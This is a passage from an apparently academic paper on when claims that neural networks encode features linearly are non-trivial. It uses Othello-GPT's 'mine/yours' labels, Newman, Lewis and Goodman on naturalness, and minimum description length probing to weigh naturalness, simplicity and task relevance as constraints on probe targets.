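which is linear in h′. Much of the evidence about numbers is more fragile. Principal components and the relative distances between activation vectors survive similarities, but not affine maps in general. Suppose a network carries log n on one axis and n/1,000 on another. For the numbers from 1 to 100, log n varies much more, so the first principal component follows log n and the distances look logarithmic. If we stretch the second axis by a factor of 1,000, the first component follows n and the distances look linear.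 The same two linear probes work before and after. So the results of Cacioli and of Fu, Li and colleagues support a claim about the geometry of the activations, which requires more than the claim that log n is linearly decodable.

Researchers cannot always choose the group of transformations freely, because some transformations leave the model's behaviour unchanged. An attention head compares query vectors with key vectors by taking their inner products. In ordinary attention, multiplying all the queries by an invertible matrix and all the keys by the transpose of its inverse leaves every inner product the same. The model still computes the same function, but the angles between keys may change completely. A claim about those angles is therefore about one way of writing down the model. Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry of a particular trained network is a fact about that network,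 but they want evidence that it is stable across training runs before anyone generalizes from it.

The warning that "admissibility alone carries no content" also applies to targets. A researcher can make any claim invariant by permitting no recodings, or fall back on "linear in some parameterization" by permitting all of them.

These groups act on activations, but the triviality objection is about targets. The claims that a network encodes n linearly and that it encodes log n linearly are both unchanged by every affine transformation of the activations, so the equivalence group cannot decide between them. The same is true of the claim about the renamed activations. A linearity claim would also have to specify a second group, containing the allowed changes to the target. If that group were affine, a researcher could not switch between n and log n after seeing the results.

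The architecture sets a minimum for the group of allowed recodings of the activations. The relations one wants to preserve, such as addition for numbers or adjacency for days, play a similar role for targets. But a researcher can declare an interval scale for 512 variables that merely rename the activations, and these variables remain linearly encoded under every affine change to the activations or the targets. Invariance limits only how a target may be rescaled after someone has chosen it, so it doesn't rule out choosing these variables.

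## Naturalness: admitting only targets that are not contrived

Most people would object that the 512 renamed activations are made up, whereas the colour of a disc and the player to move are real features of the game. One could make this a rule and allow linearity claims only about targets that are natural rather than contrived. Philosophers have tried the same fix on older arguments in which a claim about the world becomes trivially true because someone may choose the relations or words freely.

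### Newman's objection to Russell

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell held that we can know only the structure of events we do not perceive. For instance, we can infer that the causes of different pitches form a series, as the pitches do, but we cannot know what those causes are like in themselves.

The mathematician Max Newman replied a year later in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (Newman, 1928), which began by defining sameness of structure. Two collections, each with its own relation, have the same structure if we can pair off their members so that two members of one collection are related exactly when their partners in the other are. For example, if we draw a dot for each person in a group and a line between the dots of any two who know each other, the drawing has the same structure as the group, even though the dots don't resemble people.

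A collection has structure only through some relation among its members, and relations are easy to find. For example, we can pair four strangers with four dots, draw any pattern of lines between the dots, and call two strangers "linked" whenever a line joins their dots. The strangers then have the structure of the drawing. The statement "there is a relation that gives the world structure W" is therefore true of any world with the right number of things in it. Newman concluded that if we knew only the structure of the unperceived world in this sense, we would know only how many things it contains.

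The free-recoding argument for complete states follows the same steps:

| | Newman | Free recoding |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Some relation gives the collection structure W | Some recoding makes the complete state linear |
| Starting point | A collection with as many members as W has points | A network with different activations for different states |
| Pairing | Each member with a point of W | Each state with its activation vector |
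| Definition | Two members are related when their points are | A state's variables are the entries of its vector |
| What the claim still tells us | The number of members | That the state is decodable |

Newman's argument and the recoding argument both copy the desired structure from something that already has it. Newman can pair members with points however he likes, but the network determines which activation vector belongs to which state. The recoding argument can therefore fail for a partial target, an exception that Newman's argument doesn't have.

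The arguments also differ in how hard they are to answer. Newman thought that the only important statements about structure concern "a given, definite, relation", and specifying that relation amounts to naming the parameterization. Russell could not easily specify it, because he would have had to know something about the relation besides its structure, and he had denied that anyone could. A researcher who studies Othello-GPT can specify it simply by saying which discs count as "mine".

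### Why a ban on lists is not enough

Newman also considered whether Russell could exclude made-up relations by admitting only "real" relations and rejecting "fictitious" ones, those defined only by listing the things they hold between. His counterexample has four events named *a*, *α*, *β* and *γ*, and a relation that links *a* to each of the other three. This relation is fictitious if it is defined by listing those pairs. But the relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets" links the same pairs and is real, though trivial. One can find a similar relation for any number of events and any structure.

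The renamed activations avoid a ban on lists in the same way. The ban would exclude a table that gives 512 numbers for every transcript, but not the instruction "run the network on the transcript and write down the 512 activations", which is a general rule that also works for new transcripts.

Russell's last resort would have been to separate important relations from trivial ones. Newman thought this was hopeless because nobody could compare the importance of relations when all they knew was which things the relations linked. Importance would then have to be a basic quality of the world that no one could analyse further, which he found absurd. This part of his argument does not carry over to probing, because researchers know a great deal about colours, turns and dates besides which inputs have them, and this gives them a basis for comparing their importance.

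Newman's conditions for a successful restriction also apply to claims about linear encoding. It must be impossible to prove by logic alone that, for any structure, some admitted relation produces it, and there must be evidence that for some structures no admitted relation does. A rule for admissible targets is therefore useful only if a network can fail to encode them linearly and some networks do fail.

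### Lewis's elite properties

In *Putnam's Paradox*, the philosopher David Lewis (1984) defended the kind of distinction that Newman had dismissed. He was answering Hilary Putnam's argument that a scientific theory that passes every possible test cannot be false. Putnam held that only our intention that our theories be true fixes what our words refer to, and that in any large enough world some assignment of things to words makes a consistent theory true. Lewis noted that Newman had anticipated this argument. He found its conclusion incredible and looked for the missing constraint on reference.

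Lewis (1983) explains in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* that any class of things, however miscellaneous, counts as a property in a weak sense. Any two things, even perfect duplicates, share infinitely many such properties and differ in infinitely many others. Only a small minority of properties account for real resemblances and causal powers. Lewis called these natural and held that they are more eligible than other properties to be what a word means.

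Naturalness comes in degrees. The most natural properties are the fundamental physical ones, such as mass and charge. Other properties are less natural the longer the chain of definitions that connects them to these. Being silver is more natural than being metal, which is more natural than being green. A word can refer to something quite unnatural, but only if that interpretation has other advantages that make up for it.

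Lewis applied this to a puzzle of Saul Kripke's about an operation called "quus". In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, *x* quus *y* is the ordinary sum of *x* and *y* if that sum is below 57, and 5 otherwise. Everything a pupil has done with small numbers fits both addition and quus. Lewis argued that the pupil nevertheless means addition, because addition is more natural and is therefore the default interpretation unless something positive favours quus.

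Lewis faced a trick much like the renamed activations in his account of the laws of nature, which he took to be the regularities in whichever true theory best balances simplicity and strength. One can make any theory simple by inventing a predicate F that applies to everything in the worlds where the theory is true and to nothing elsewhere, since the whole theory then becomes "everything is F". Lewis therefore let the axioms mention only perfectly natural properties.

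The same remedy would exclude the renamed activations, because their labels stand in for a whole network, much as the single word F stands in for a whole theory. "Gives 0.37 at the seventeenth activation" may be a natural description of a computer's state, but it is a highly unnatural property of an Othello transcript, since one can define it only through the network's millions of weights.

Lewis's standard helps much less in choosing between "black" and "mine". On a wooden board, colour is the more natural property, because a black disc reflects less light than a white one, whereas "mine" also depends on whose turn it is. But Lewis thought that correct interpretations do best *on balance*, when one weighs naturalness against fit. That is why, he said, people had words for cats and stars long before they had any for the more natural properties of quarks. The mine/yours labels fit Othello-GPT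 far better than the colour labels, so they could do best on balance too. Lewis conceded that this trade-off is vague, and he gave no figure for how much more accurate a less natural label has to be.

Putnam objected that any such constraint is just more theory. If Lewis adds the sentence "our words refer to natural properties", some perverse interpretation will make that sentence true by giving "natural" an odd meaning. Lewis replied that our words must actually refer to natural properties, and that making the sentence true is not enough. This seems right, and researchers likewise can't make a target natural by calling it natural in a paper.

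Putnam also called the idea of elite properties "spooky" and "medieval-sounding". Lewis answered that physicists claim to discover which properties are elite. That is a reasonable defence for charge and mass, but no science ranks the properties of board games or film reviews. Not all philosophers agree that Lewis's own theories need a distinction between elite and other properties. *No Work For a Theory of Universals* proposes ways to modify his accounts to avoid any commitment to perfectly natural properties.

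### Grue on the Othello board

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue", which has the same logical form as "mine". *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New* (Norton, 2003) defines it relative to some future time. A thing examined before that time is grue if it is green, and any other thing is grue if it is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. These observations seem to support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the second claim implies that emeralds first examined after the chosen time will be blue.

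Considering only things that are green or blue, let g be 1 for green and 0 for blue, let l be 1 if nobody examines the thing before the chosen time, and let u be 1 if it is grue. Then

u = g ⊕ l

For an occupied Othello square, let b be 1 if the disc is black, let w be 1 if white is to move, and let m be 1 if the disc is mine. Then

m = b ⊕ w

which is the earlier formula for "mine", with w in place of 1 ⊕ t.

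Goodman argued that "grue" cannot be rejected just because its definition mentions a time, since whether a definition does so depends on which words one starts with. Let "bleen" apply to blue things examined before the chosen time and to green things otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define a green thing as one that is grue if examined before that time and bleen otherwise. In symbols, g = u ⊕ l, and for the same reason b = m ⊕ w. If mentioning the turn makes "mine" contrived, it also makes "black" contrived for anyone who starts from "mine", so the form of the definitions cannot show which label is the contrived one.

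Experiments on Othello nevertheless have an advantage over observations of emeralds. All the emeralds were observed before the chosen time, so "green" and "grue" agree on all the evidence. The Othello games include positions with white to move, where "black" and "mine" apply to different discs. If Nanda and colleagues had looked only at positions with black to move, the two labels would have applied to the same discs, and a linear probe would have done equally well with either. That probe would then presumably have called most black discs white, and vice versa, in positions with white to move.

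Norton argues that facts outside the definitions usually break the symmetry. Gems of one kind tend to share physical properties, including colour, but not properties like grue. Recoding all of science to match would restore the symmetry, but Norton says we would then have good reason to think that the two sciences were two notations for the same facts. In his example, every length and duration doubles overnight and every mass halves. If we ignore gravity, all the laws of physics stay the same. An emerald that reflected green light at 550 terahertz now reflects infrared light at 275 terahertz, but no measurement could reveal this, because every instrument has changed as well. The pairs (colour, turn) and (mine, turn) are also two notations for the same facts, as long as nobody makes a claim about colour or "mine" alone.

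Othello gives reasons both for and against treating "mine" and "yours" as natural labels for discs. Until someone flips it, a black disc stays black but switches between "mine" and "yours" at every move, because the player to move changes. A disc that a move flips stays "yours", because its owner and the player to move both change. This makes "mine" as awkward as "grue" for describing what happens to the discs. But the rule for legal moves is simpler in terms of "mine" and "yours".

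### The familiar vocabulary

Goodman's own solution relies on past use, not on how the world is divided up. He preferred "green" to "grue" because people have often made predictions with "green" and hardly ever with "grue". He called a predicate "entrenched" if it had often been used this way. This favours familiar vocabulary by design, and a community that had always made its predictions with "grue" would have to prefer "grue". *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (online 2022) argues that entrenchment does not adequately solve the riddle.

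Othello-GPT is a problem for the rule that probe targets must be entrenched. The entrenched terms are black and white, which appear in the rules of the game and in the names of the players. Li and colleagues used them in 2022, and their linear probes failed. A researcher who admitted only entrenched targets would have stopped there and missed the linear encoding in terms of "mine" and "yours". Those labels have since become fairly entrenched among interpretability researchers, but only because the probe worked, so their popularity is no independent reason to trust them.

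Entrenchment is more useful as a default. A researcher who uses the labels everyone already uses has probably not searched through many others, and one who replaces them should explain why.

### Natural for people, in the world or for the network

"Natural" has three meanings here, which is part of the difficulty. A target can be natural for people because they habitually describe things that way, which is roughly Goodman's entrenchment. It can be natural in the world because it marks a real similarity, as Lewis thought, whether or not anyone has a word for it. Or it can be natural for the network because the network's computation is organized around it.

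A target can be natural in one of these senses but not in another. The last digit of a number is natural for people who write numbers in base ten, but nothing about the whole numbers themselves singles out ten. Yet Fu, Zhou and colleagues found strong patterns with a period of ten in every language model they examined. A rule that admitted only targets natural in the world would probably exclude the last digit, although the models seem to represent it. As a description of an Othello disc, "mine" is less familiar than "black" and further from physics, but it appears to suit Othello-GPT better.

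Naturalness for the network seems like the right standard, since a linearity claim is about a network, but it risks making the claim circular. If "natural for the network" just means "linear in the network's activations", then "this network encodes its natural variables linearly" is true by definition, even for a network with random weights, whose renamed activations would count as its natural variables. A nonlinear feature could also never count against the linear representation hypothesis, because it would by definition not be natural for the network.

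Lewis rejected a similar definition that counted properties as natural because they happen to feature in our thoughts. He argued that we must already treat some properties as more eligible than others to work out what someone is thinking about, so we cannot use their thoughts to determine which properties are eligible. Likewise, if researchers using probes need a standard of naturalness to decide which linear fits are meaningful, they cannot derive that standard from the fits.

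They need another kind of evidence, such as the attention heads in Othello-GPT that attend only to every second move. These heads suggest that the network sorts moves by player.

### Earning a place across networks

The best defence of the naturalness rule lets researchers discover whether a target is natural by studying it, so nobody has to certify it in advance. Lewis thought that scientists discover natural properties and laws together. Physicists posited the "colours" of quarks to state laws about them, and the success of the laws was the reason to believe in the colours. A probe target could similarly count as natural if it appeared in generalizations that hold for many networks besides the one that suggested it.

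For Othello, a researcher could choose the mine/yours labels and several rivals before training anything. The rivals could include the combinations of colour with unrelated bits suggested earlier as a control. The researcher would then train many networks with different designs, starting weights and sets of games, and fit linear probes for every labelling. If "mine" were linear in nearly all the networks and the rivals in few or none, the mine/yours labels would describe something general about how such networks represent Othello.

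The mine/yours labels also worked on Hazineh and colleagues' separate network, but its design and training games were much like those of the first network, so the existing evidence is only partial. An obvious next step would be to fit linear probes with both sets of labels to Yuan and Søgaard's seven models, which differ more in design.

Newman's second condition also requires networks in which a label is not linear. In a network trained to predict how many black discs the final board will have, absolute colour might well be linear and "mine" might not. Such a result would show that the labels can distinguish between networks. If "mine" were linear in every network, even those with random weights, we would learn very little from it about what any of them had learned.

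Agreement between networks also counts for less when the networks are closely related. Fu, Li and colleagues compared number scales in seven models. The logarithm fitted five of them well, all Qwen models, and fitted the other two poorly. Cacioli's results for Llama and Mistral are better evidence that compression of large numbers is widespread.

Networks can also agree because they learned from text with the same conventions. The period-ten pattern, for example, appears in the training text. One could test whether it comes from people's notation by training models on text with numbers written in base twelve and checking whether the main period changes to twelve. If it did, the last digit would still be a legitimate target for models trained on ordinary text, but its recurrence across networks would reflect how people write numbers rather than a general fact about numbers or networks.

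Alternatively, we could admit a target if it explains several findings about a single network. The mine/yours labels do well on this test because they fit the probe's accuracy, the effect of adding a vector and the behaviour of the attention heads. But the renamed activations could pass it too. If they include the activations at every position in the game, the later layers compute everything from them, so together with the weights they predict all of the network's later behaviour. They fail only when we test them on another network, where there is no reason to expect the seventeenth activation to mean the same thing.

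The test therefore relies mostly on the comparison across networks. But if a network has learned an unusual variable that no other network uses, a correct description of that variable would fail along with the contrived ones, even if the network depended on it.

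## Simplicity: charging for the complexity of the recoding

Defining the 512 renamed activations requires specifying a network, whereas the rule behind "mine" and "yours" fits on one line. This suggests measuring how complex a recoding is instead of judging whether it is natural. A researcher may use any recoding φ, but has to count the bits needed to specify φ, the probe and the probe's errors. The target counts as linearly encoded only if this total is smaller than the total for a nonlinear probe on the original labels.

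### Description length

The bits come from the theory of data compression. Suppose that Alice wants to send Bob a long list of labels as a string of zeros and ones. She saves space by giving common labels short codewords and rare labels long ones. Bob can tell where each codeword ends if no codeword is the beginning of another. Such a code with codeword lengths ℓ₁, ℓ₂, … exists exactly when

2^(−ℓ₁) + 2^(−ℓ₂) + … ≤ 1

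This is Kraft's inequality, and it means that shortening one codeword limits how short the others can be. The best length for a label with probability q is −log₂ q bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and 3 bits for 1/8. These lengths need not be whole numbers, but *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) notes that arithmetic coding, which encodes a whole sequence at once, can come close to their total.

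A probe gives each possible label a probability, so it also defines a code. If the probe gives the true label a probability of 0.99, Alice needs about 0.014 bits to send it, and if it gives the true label 0.01, she needs 6.6. But Bob cannot decode the message without the probe. The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978, therefore adds the two costs and prefers the theory with the smallest sum. For a recoded target and a linear probe, the sum is

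L(φ) + L(W, b) + Σᵢ −log₂ p(φ(zᵢ) | hᵢ)

where L(φ) is the number of bits that state the recoding, L(W, b) is the number that state the probe, and the last term is the cost of the labels. Bob already has the activations. He decodes φ(z) and then undoes φ to get z. With a nonlinear probe on the original labels, there is no φ to pay for, but the probe itself usually costs more.

The rival probe in this comparison has to come from a fixed family, such as networks with one hidden layer. Recoding the labels amounts to enlarging the linear probe, so a rival that could use any nonlinear function could reproduce the recoded probe with a description at most a few bits longer. Alternatively, we could call the target linearly encoded if its *shortest* description consists of a linear probe and a recoding. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) takes this second approach to a related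 question. It divides the description of a representation into a language, sentences in that language, a function from sentences to vectors, and corrections for errors, and it calls the representation compositional if the shortest program has this form.

### What the Othello labels cost

The published accuracies allow a rough estimate for Othello-GPT. The rule behind the labels "mine" and "yours" can be written as "swap colours on even moves", which has 26 characters, or 208 bits at eight bits per character. About 47 per cent of the 64 squares are occupied, or 30 discs per board. A linear probe for black and white learns almost nothing about colour, so Alice has to send about 30 bits per board for the colours. With the new labels and 99.5 per cent accuracy, she needs about 2.5 bits if the probe's probabilities are well calibrated, and at most one more to tell Bob whose turn it is. The rule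 therefore shortens the message by about 26 bits per board, and the total reduction matches the rule's own 208 bits by the eighth board.

The proposal requires a comparison with a nonlinear probe, which is a stronger baseline. The same calculation gives nearly 7 bits per board for Li and colleagues' best nonlinear probe, which was 98.3 per cent accurate. The recoded linear probe saves only about 3 bits per board against that, so it needs about 65 boards to make up the 208 bits. But this comparison leaves out the bits needed to describe the probes' weights. For each square, a linear probe with three outputs has 1,536 weights, while a probe with a hidden layer of 512 units has about 264,000. Unless most of those weights can be described in very few bits, the linear probe has a much shorter total description.

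### Paying for the probe while it learns

It is hard to say how many bits are needed to describe a weight, because a weight is a real number and the answer depends on how precisely Alice states it and which values she expects. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) points out that the simple two-part code leaves open how to describe the hypothesis, and that the same hypothesis can have a short description under one code and a very long one under another.

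Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offered a way to avoid sending the weights at all. In their online code, also called a prequential code, Alice and Bob agree in advance on the form of the probe, its learning algorithm and its random seeds. Alice sends a small first block of t₁ labels with no probe, at log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels. Both of them train the same probe on this block, and Alice uses it to encode the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all n labels. The total is

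L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(block i + 1 | activations)

where θᵢ stands for the probe's weights after training on the first i blocks. Voita and Titov ended their blocks at 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 per cent of the data and so on up to 100 per cent. A probe that learns a simple pattern from a few examples makes the later blocks cheap. A probe that has to memorize each case stays expensive for longer.

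They tried this on ELMo, with the real and random tags of Hewitt and Liang's experiment. Code lengths are in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, real tags | Online code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, presumably because neither ELMo's vectors there nor the random tags depend on context. But the random tags took far more bits to encode, because the probe needed many more examples to learn them. For comparison, a code that ignored the activations would have needed about 5.1 million bits. Voita and Titov tried ten probes of different sizes and depths. Accuracy at layer 0 was higher on the random tags for eight of them, but the code for the random tags was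 longer for all ten.

Researchers still use the method. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) applies online code lengths and control tasks to a model of time series. Voita and Titov estimated the probe's description length by subtracting the fully trained probe's log loss from the online code length, and two other papers from 2026 develop the theory behind this estimate. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* describes it as the area between the learning curve and its final level. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* proves that a closely related quantity, the prequential regret, is an upper bound on the description length of the trained parameters, relative to the distribution of parameters that the learning algorithm produces. Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier had earlier relied on this idea as an intuition.

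However, the online code does not account for the complexity of a recoding. If the researcher changes the labels before Alice starts, the code length depends only on how hard the new labels are to learn, no matter how elaborate the rule that produced them. In the extreme case, the new labels are the activations, which Bob already has, so the message takes no bits. The researcher therefore has to add L(φ) separately, and Bob has to end up with the *original* labels.

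### How many recodings there are

The cost of φ depends on how many alternatives it has to be told apart from. A target with n bits has 2ⁿ states, and a recoding that keeps n bits rearranges these states, which can happen in (2ⁿ)! ways. Many of the results differ only in the order of the bits, which can change in n! ways, or in which bits have been flipped, which can change in 2ⁿ ways. The number of parameterizations that differ by more than this is

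(2ⁿ)! / (2ⁿ · n!)

| Bits in the state | Different parameterizations | Bits to pick one out | Those that use only XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.6 | 3 |
| 3 | 840 | 9.7 | 28 |
| 4 | about 5.4 × 10¹⁰ | 35.7 | 840 |

The last column counts the parameterizations in which every new bit is an XOR of some of the old ones, possibly flipped. All parameterizations of two bits have this form, but only a tiny minority do with four bits.

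One disc and the turn show all three parameterizations for n = 2:

| Situation | Colour (black = 1) | Turn (black = 1) | Mine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black disc, black to move | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Black disc, white to move | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| White disc, black to move | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| White disc, white to move | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Any two of the three columns distinguish the four situations and determine the third column, so there are three parameterizations: (colour, turn), (mine, turn) and (colour, mine). If a network encodes only "mine" and the turn, on separate axes, then (mine, turn) is the only parameterization in which a flat boundary can read each bit.

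With three bits on three axes, a flat boundary can separate the two values of every feature in only 5 of the 840 parameterizations. One is the original, and the other four consist of majority votes, such as whether at least two of the three bits are 1, with or without one of the bits flipped first. So even in this small case, a linearity claim that specifies its parameterization excludes more than 99 per cent of the alternatives. If the claim requires exact linear equations instead of flat boundaries, only the original parameterization qualifies.

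There are 3⁶⁴, or about 3.4 × 10³⁰, ways to fill the 64 squares of an Othello board with black, white or empty. By Stirling's approximation, specifying an arbitrary one-to-one recoding of N states takes about N(log₂ N − 1.44) bits, which is roughly 3 × 10³² here. (Excluding boards with an empty square in the centre, which cannot occur in play, only lowers this to about 7 × 10³¹.) Sending a full board without any probe takes at most 101 bits, so a table this large could not save bits overall until Alice had sent about 3 × 10³⁰ boards, roughly the number of possible boards.

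Hardly any of these recodings have a description shorter than a lookup table. There are fewer than 2ᵏ strings with fewer than k bits, so fewer than one recoding in a thousand can have a description more than ten bits shorter than its number in a complete list of recodings. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025) uses the same kind of argument to show that random one-to-one codes are, on average, far more complex than codes built from reusable parts. The mine/yours rule is an exception because the same swap applies to all 64 squares.

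Counting the bits needed to describe φ also corrects for researchers trying many labellings and reporting the best. Suppose a researcher considers combining colour with each of 1,000 other bits. Stating which bit was used takes about 10 bits. If the colours of n discs were coin flips unrelated to the activations, the probability that *any* of the 1,000 labellings would shorten the message by 20 bits, even after counting those 10, is at most 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. This follows from Kraft's inequality, which allows at most 2ⁿ⁻²⁰ of the 2ⁿ possible colour sequences to have codewords of n − 20 bits or fewer. The mine/yours labels save more than 20 bits on a single board.

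### Precedents in linguistics and statistics

Linguists call a language compositional if the meaning of a whole expression is a function of the meanings of its parts. In *Minimum Description Length and Compositionality*, Zadrozny recalls his earlier proof that this definition excludes nothing, because any assignment of meanings can be encoded as a compositional one. One could even give meanings to single letters and make the meaning of every sentence a function of those. To make the definition restrictive, he proposed reserving the word "compositional" for the simplest semantics that satisfies it.

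His example combines ten verbs with a hundred nouns to make 1,000 phrases. All have regular meanings except "kick bucket", which means "die". Tables that make every phrase compositional, including the idiom, take about 30,000 symbols. Merging words into classes whenever this shortens the description produces a grammar of fewer than 300 symbols, in which the idiom has its own rule. A description of a linear encoding could work the same way, with one short rule for most cases and some added length for each exception.

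Statistics has a precedent that is closer to probing. Canonical correlation analysis finds a weighted sum of each of two sets of variables, such as the school grades and the medical measurements of the same people, so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. Kernel canonical correlation analysis replaces the weighted sums with functions f and g from a large family. The family is defined by a kernel, a formula for how similar two data points are. For each set, the computation uses a table of the similarities between all pairs of points.

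Bach and Jordan (2002), in *Kernel Independent Component Analysis*, explain why this fails without a penalty. If the tables are invertible matrices, f and g can take any values on the sample. For example, both can be 1 for the first person and 0 for everyone else, which makes the correlation perfect even if the medical measurements are random numbers. The popular Gaussian kernel gives invertible matrices whenever the data points are distinct. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) shows that with this kernel every canonical correlation equals one, whatever the training data.

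Bach and Jordan's remedy is to maximize a different ratio:

cov(f(x), g(y)) / √[(var f(x) + κ‖f‖²)(var g(y) + κ‖g‖²)]

The norm ‖f‖ is large for functions that change abruptly, so a function that singles out one person now gets a low score. Fukumizu, Bach and Gretton (2007) proved in *Statistical Consistency of Kernel Canonical Correlation Analysis* that, under certain conditions, the estimated functions approach the true best ones as the sample size n grows. The penalty has to shrink to zero, but more slowly than n^(−1/3).

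A probe with a freely recoded target has half of this freedom, because only the target can be recoded. This is still enough to fit the sample perfectly if the target is continuous and every value in the sample is different. For any weights W, φ can map each value to the Wh + b of its own input. This does not work when many inputs share a label, as with the three labels for an Othello square.

Leo Breiman and Jerome Friedman had searched for optimal recodings as early as 1985. According to Bach and Jordan, their method minimizes

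E[θ(y) − Σⱼ φⱼ(xⱼ)]² / var θ(y)

over functions θ of the response and φⱼ of each predictor. If y is the target, the xⱼ are the activations and every φⱼ has to be linear, this is a search for the recoding θ that makes the target most nearly linear. Dividing by the variance stops θ from shrinking everything to zero. But θ need not be invertible. If y is either the positive or the negative square root of x, squaring it gives a perfect fit and loses the sign. A researcher who used the method to look for linear encodings would therefore have to check that the winning θ keeps the information in the target.

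A smoothness penalty excludes fits that exist only in the sample, but it does not exclude a target that is just the activations renamed. Fukumizu and colleagues mention the case in which the two variables are identical, where their consistency theorem does not apply and any function f correlates perfectly with itself. A target that copies the activations is an example of this case. The correlation is real, and the function that produces it is as smooth as possible. The complexity appears only when one has to define the target from the transcript.

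### A shorter description in which language?

The mine/yours rule takes 208 bits to state in a language with words for colours and moves. In a language with "mine" and "turn" as basic words, the mine/yours labels need no extra bits, and the black/white labels need a conversion rule instead. This is the same symmetry as in the "grue" example, measured in bits. Someone could even design a language in which a single word means "the activations of Othello-GPT", and the renamed activations would then have one of the shortest descriptions of any target.

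The usual reply is the invariance theorem for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) explains that replacing one universal programming language with another changes this length by at most a constant that does not depend on the object. The constant is roughly the length of a program that translates between the languages. Zadrozny relied on this invariance too, although he quoted Herbert Simon's remark that a structure's complexity "depends critically upon the way in which we describe it."

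The theorem is useful when one description predicts better than another. A linear probe for black and white predicts worse than one for mine and yours by about 26 bits per board, and translating between the two vocabularies takes about 200 bits. Mine and yours therefore gives the shorter total description in either language after a handful of boards. In a network with colour and turn on separate axes, black and white would give the shorter description in both languages just as quickly.

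When two descriptions predict equally well, the difference between their lengths stays the same however many boards Alice sends, and the constant, which depends on the description language, can be larger than that difference. This could easily happen in the comparison that the proposal requires. A well-trained nonlinear probe for black and white might be as accurate as the linear probe for mine and yours, so that the descriptions would differ only in the fixed number of bits needed to specify each probe. For a language with Othello-GPT built in, the constant is enormous. In a standard GPT design, eight layers with 512 activations have about 25 million weights, which take 400 million bits at 16 bits per weight.

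In the online code, the same problem arises in the choice of probe and learning algorithm, which Alice and Bob have to agree on before they start. If they agree on a probe with the colour swap built in, black and white become easy to learn. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026), which uses the same kind of code to measure what a model learns from data, therefore stresses that its measure depends on the algorithm and does not describe information in the representation.

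Researchers could agree on a language beforehand, perhaps an ordinary programming language that includes the rules of the game but no trained weights. This seems sensible, but banning weights restricts the vocabulary, much as Lewis restricted the vocabulary of his axioms. Simplicity therefore doesn't entirely replace naturalness, but it makes the choice of vocabulary matter less, because a difference of a few hundred bits cannot make a recoding that takes 10³² bits to describe count as simple.

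### The price of an error

Even with a fixed language, someone has to decide how much complexity a gain in accuracy is worth. Description length measures both φ and the label errors in bits, but the balance still depends on how many labels Alice sends, because she sends φ only once while the bits needed to correct errors add up over all the labels. For the same network, a rule that takes 200 bits to describe and saves a hundredth of a bit per board lengthens the total message for 10,000 boards and shortens it for 30,000.

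With enough data, even the renamed activations could pass. A full transcript lists each of 60 squares at most once, so sending it directly takes at most log₂(60!), or 272 bits. Defining the renamed activations takes 400 million bits, which the savings could offset after about 1.5 million games at the earliest, and Li and colleagues trained on 20 million. An ordinary nonlinear probe might well fail to recover whole transcripts, and if it did, the renamed activations would do better in the comparison.

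Sutter and colleagues reached a similar impasse with alignment maps. They concluded that without assuming linearity there is "no principled way" to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy, and they counted description-length probes among several attempts that had not ended the debate. The theorem of Fukumizu and colleagues also doesn't determine how large the penalty should be for a given sample. If one sequence of penalties shrinks slowly enough to meet the theorem's condition, so does the same sequence multiplied by a thousand. A low complexity penalty also doesn't guarantee that a feature is genuine. *Parasite Features* (2026) finds that even linear alignment maps can combine causally unrelated features into an imitation of the variable a researcher is looking for.

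A researcher can avoid choosing a sample size by reporting the number of examples at which a recoding's better fit makes up for its added complexity. Compared with a linear probe on the original labels, that number is about eight boards for "mine" and "yours", about 3 × 10³⁰ boards for an arbitrary table, and at least 1.5 million games for the renamed activations. Readers could then judge whether the recoding was worth the added complexity, although they would still have to accept the language in which the researcher had stated it.

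## Task relevance: targets fixed by what the network is trained to predict

Researchers have to choose a language in which to measure simplicity, but a network's training task is already known. A language model, for example, is trained to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. We could therefore allow only targets that are relevant to that prediction, using statisticians' exact definition of relevance.

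### Sufficient statistics

Let x be the context so far and Y whatever the network has to predict from it. A statistic T(x) is any quantity one can compute from x. It is sufficient for Y if knowing the rest of the context would not change the forecast:

P(Y | x) = P(Y | T(x))

Suppose someone draws a coin from a bag of coins with different biases, tosses it ten times and asks for the probability that the next toss will be heads. The number of heads is sufficient for this forecast because the order of the tosses doesn't matter. The full sequence is also sufficient, but it contains unnecessary information. A sufficient statistic is *minimal* if it can be computed from every other sufficient statistic.

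When there are finitely many contexts, we can always construct a minimal sufficient statistic by grouping contexts into classes that give the same probabilities for Y. A context's class is sufficient because it determines those probabilities. It is minimal because any two contexts that share a value of another sufficient statistic also give the same probabilities, and so belong to the same class.

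This rule excludes the renamed activations without relying on anyone's vocabulary. Different orders of play can lead to the same Othello position with the same player to move, and the rest of the game then doesn't depend on the order. If a network gives every transcript its own activation vector, these transcripts still get different vectors, so the renamed activations are sufficient but not minimal.

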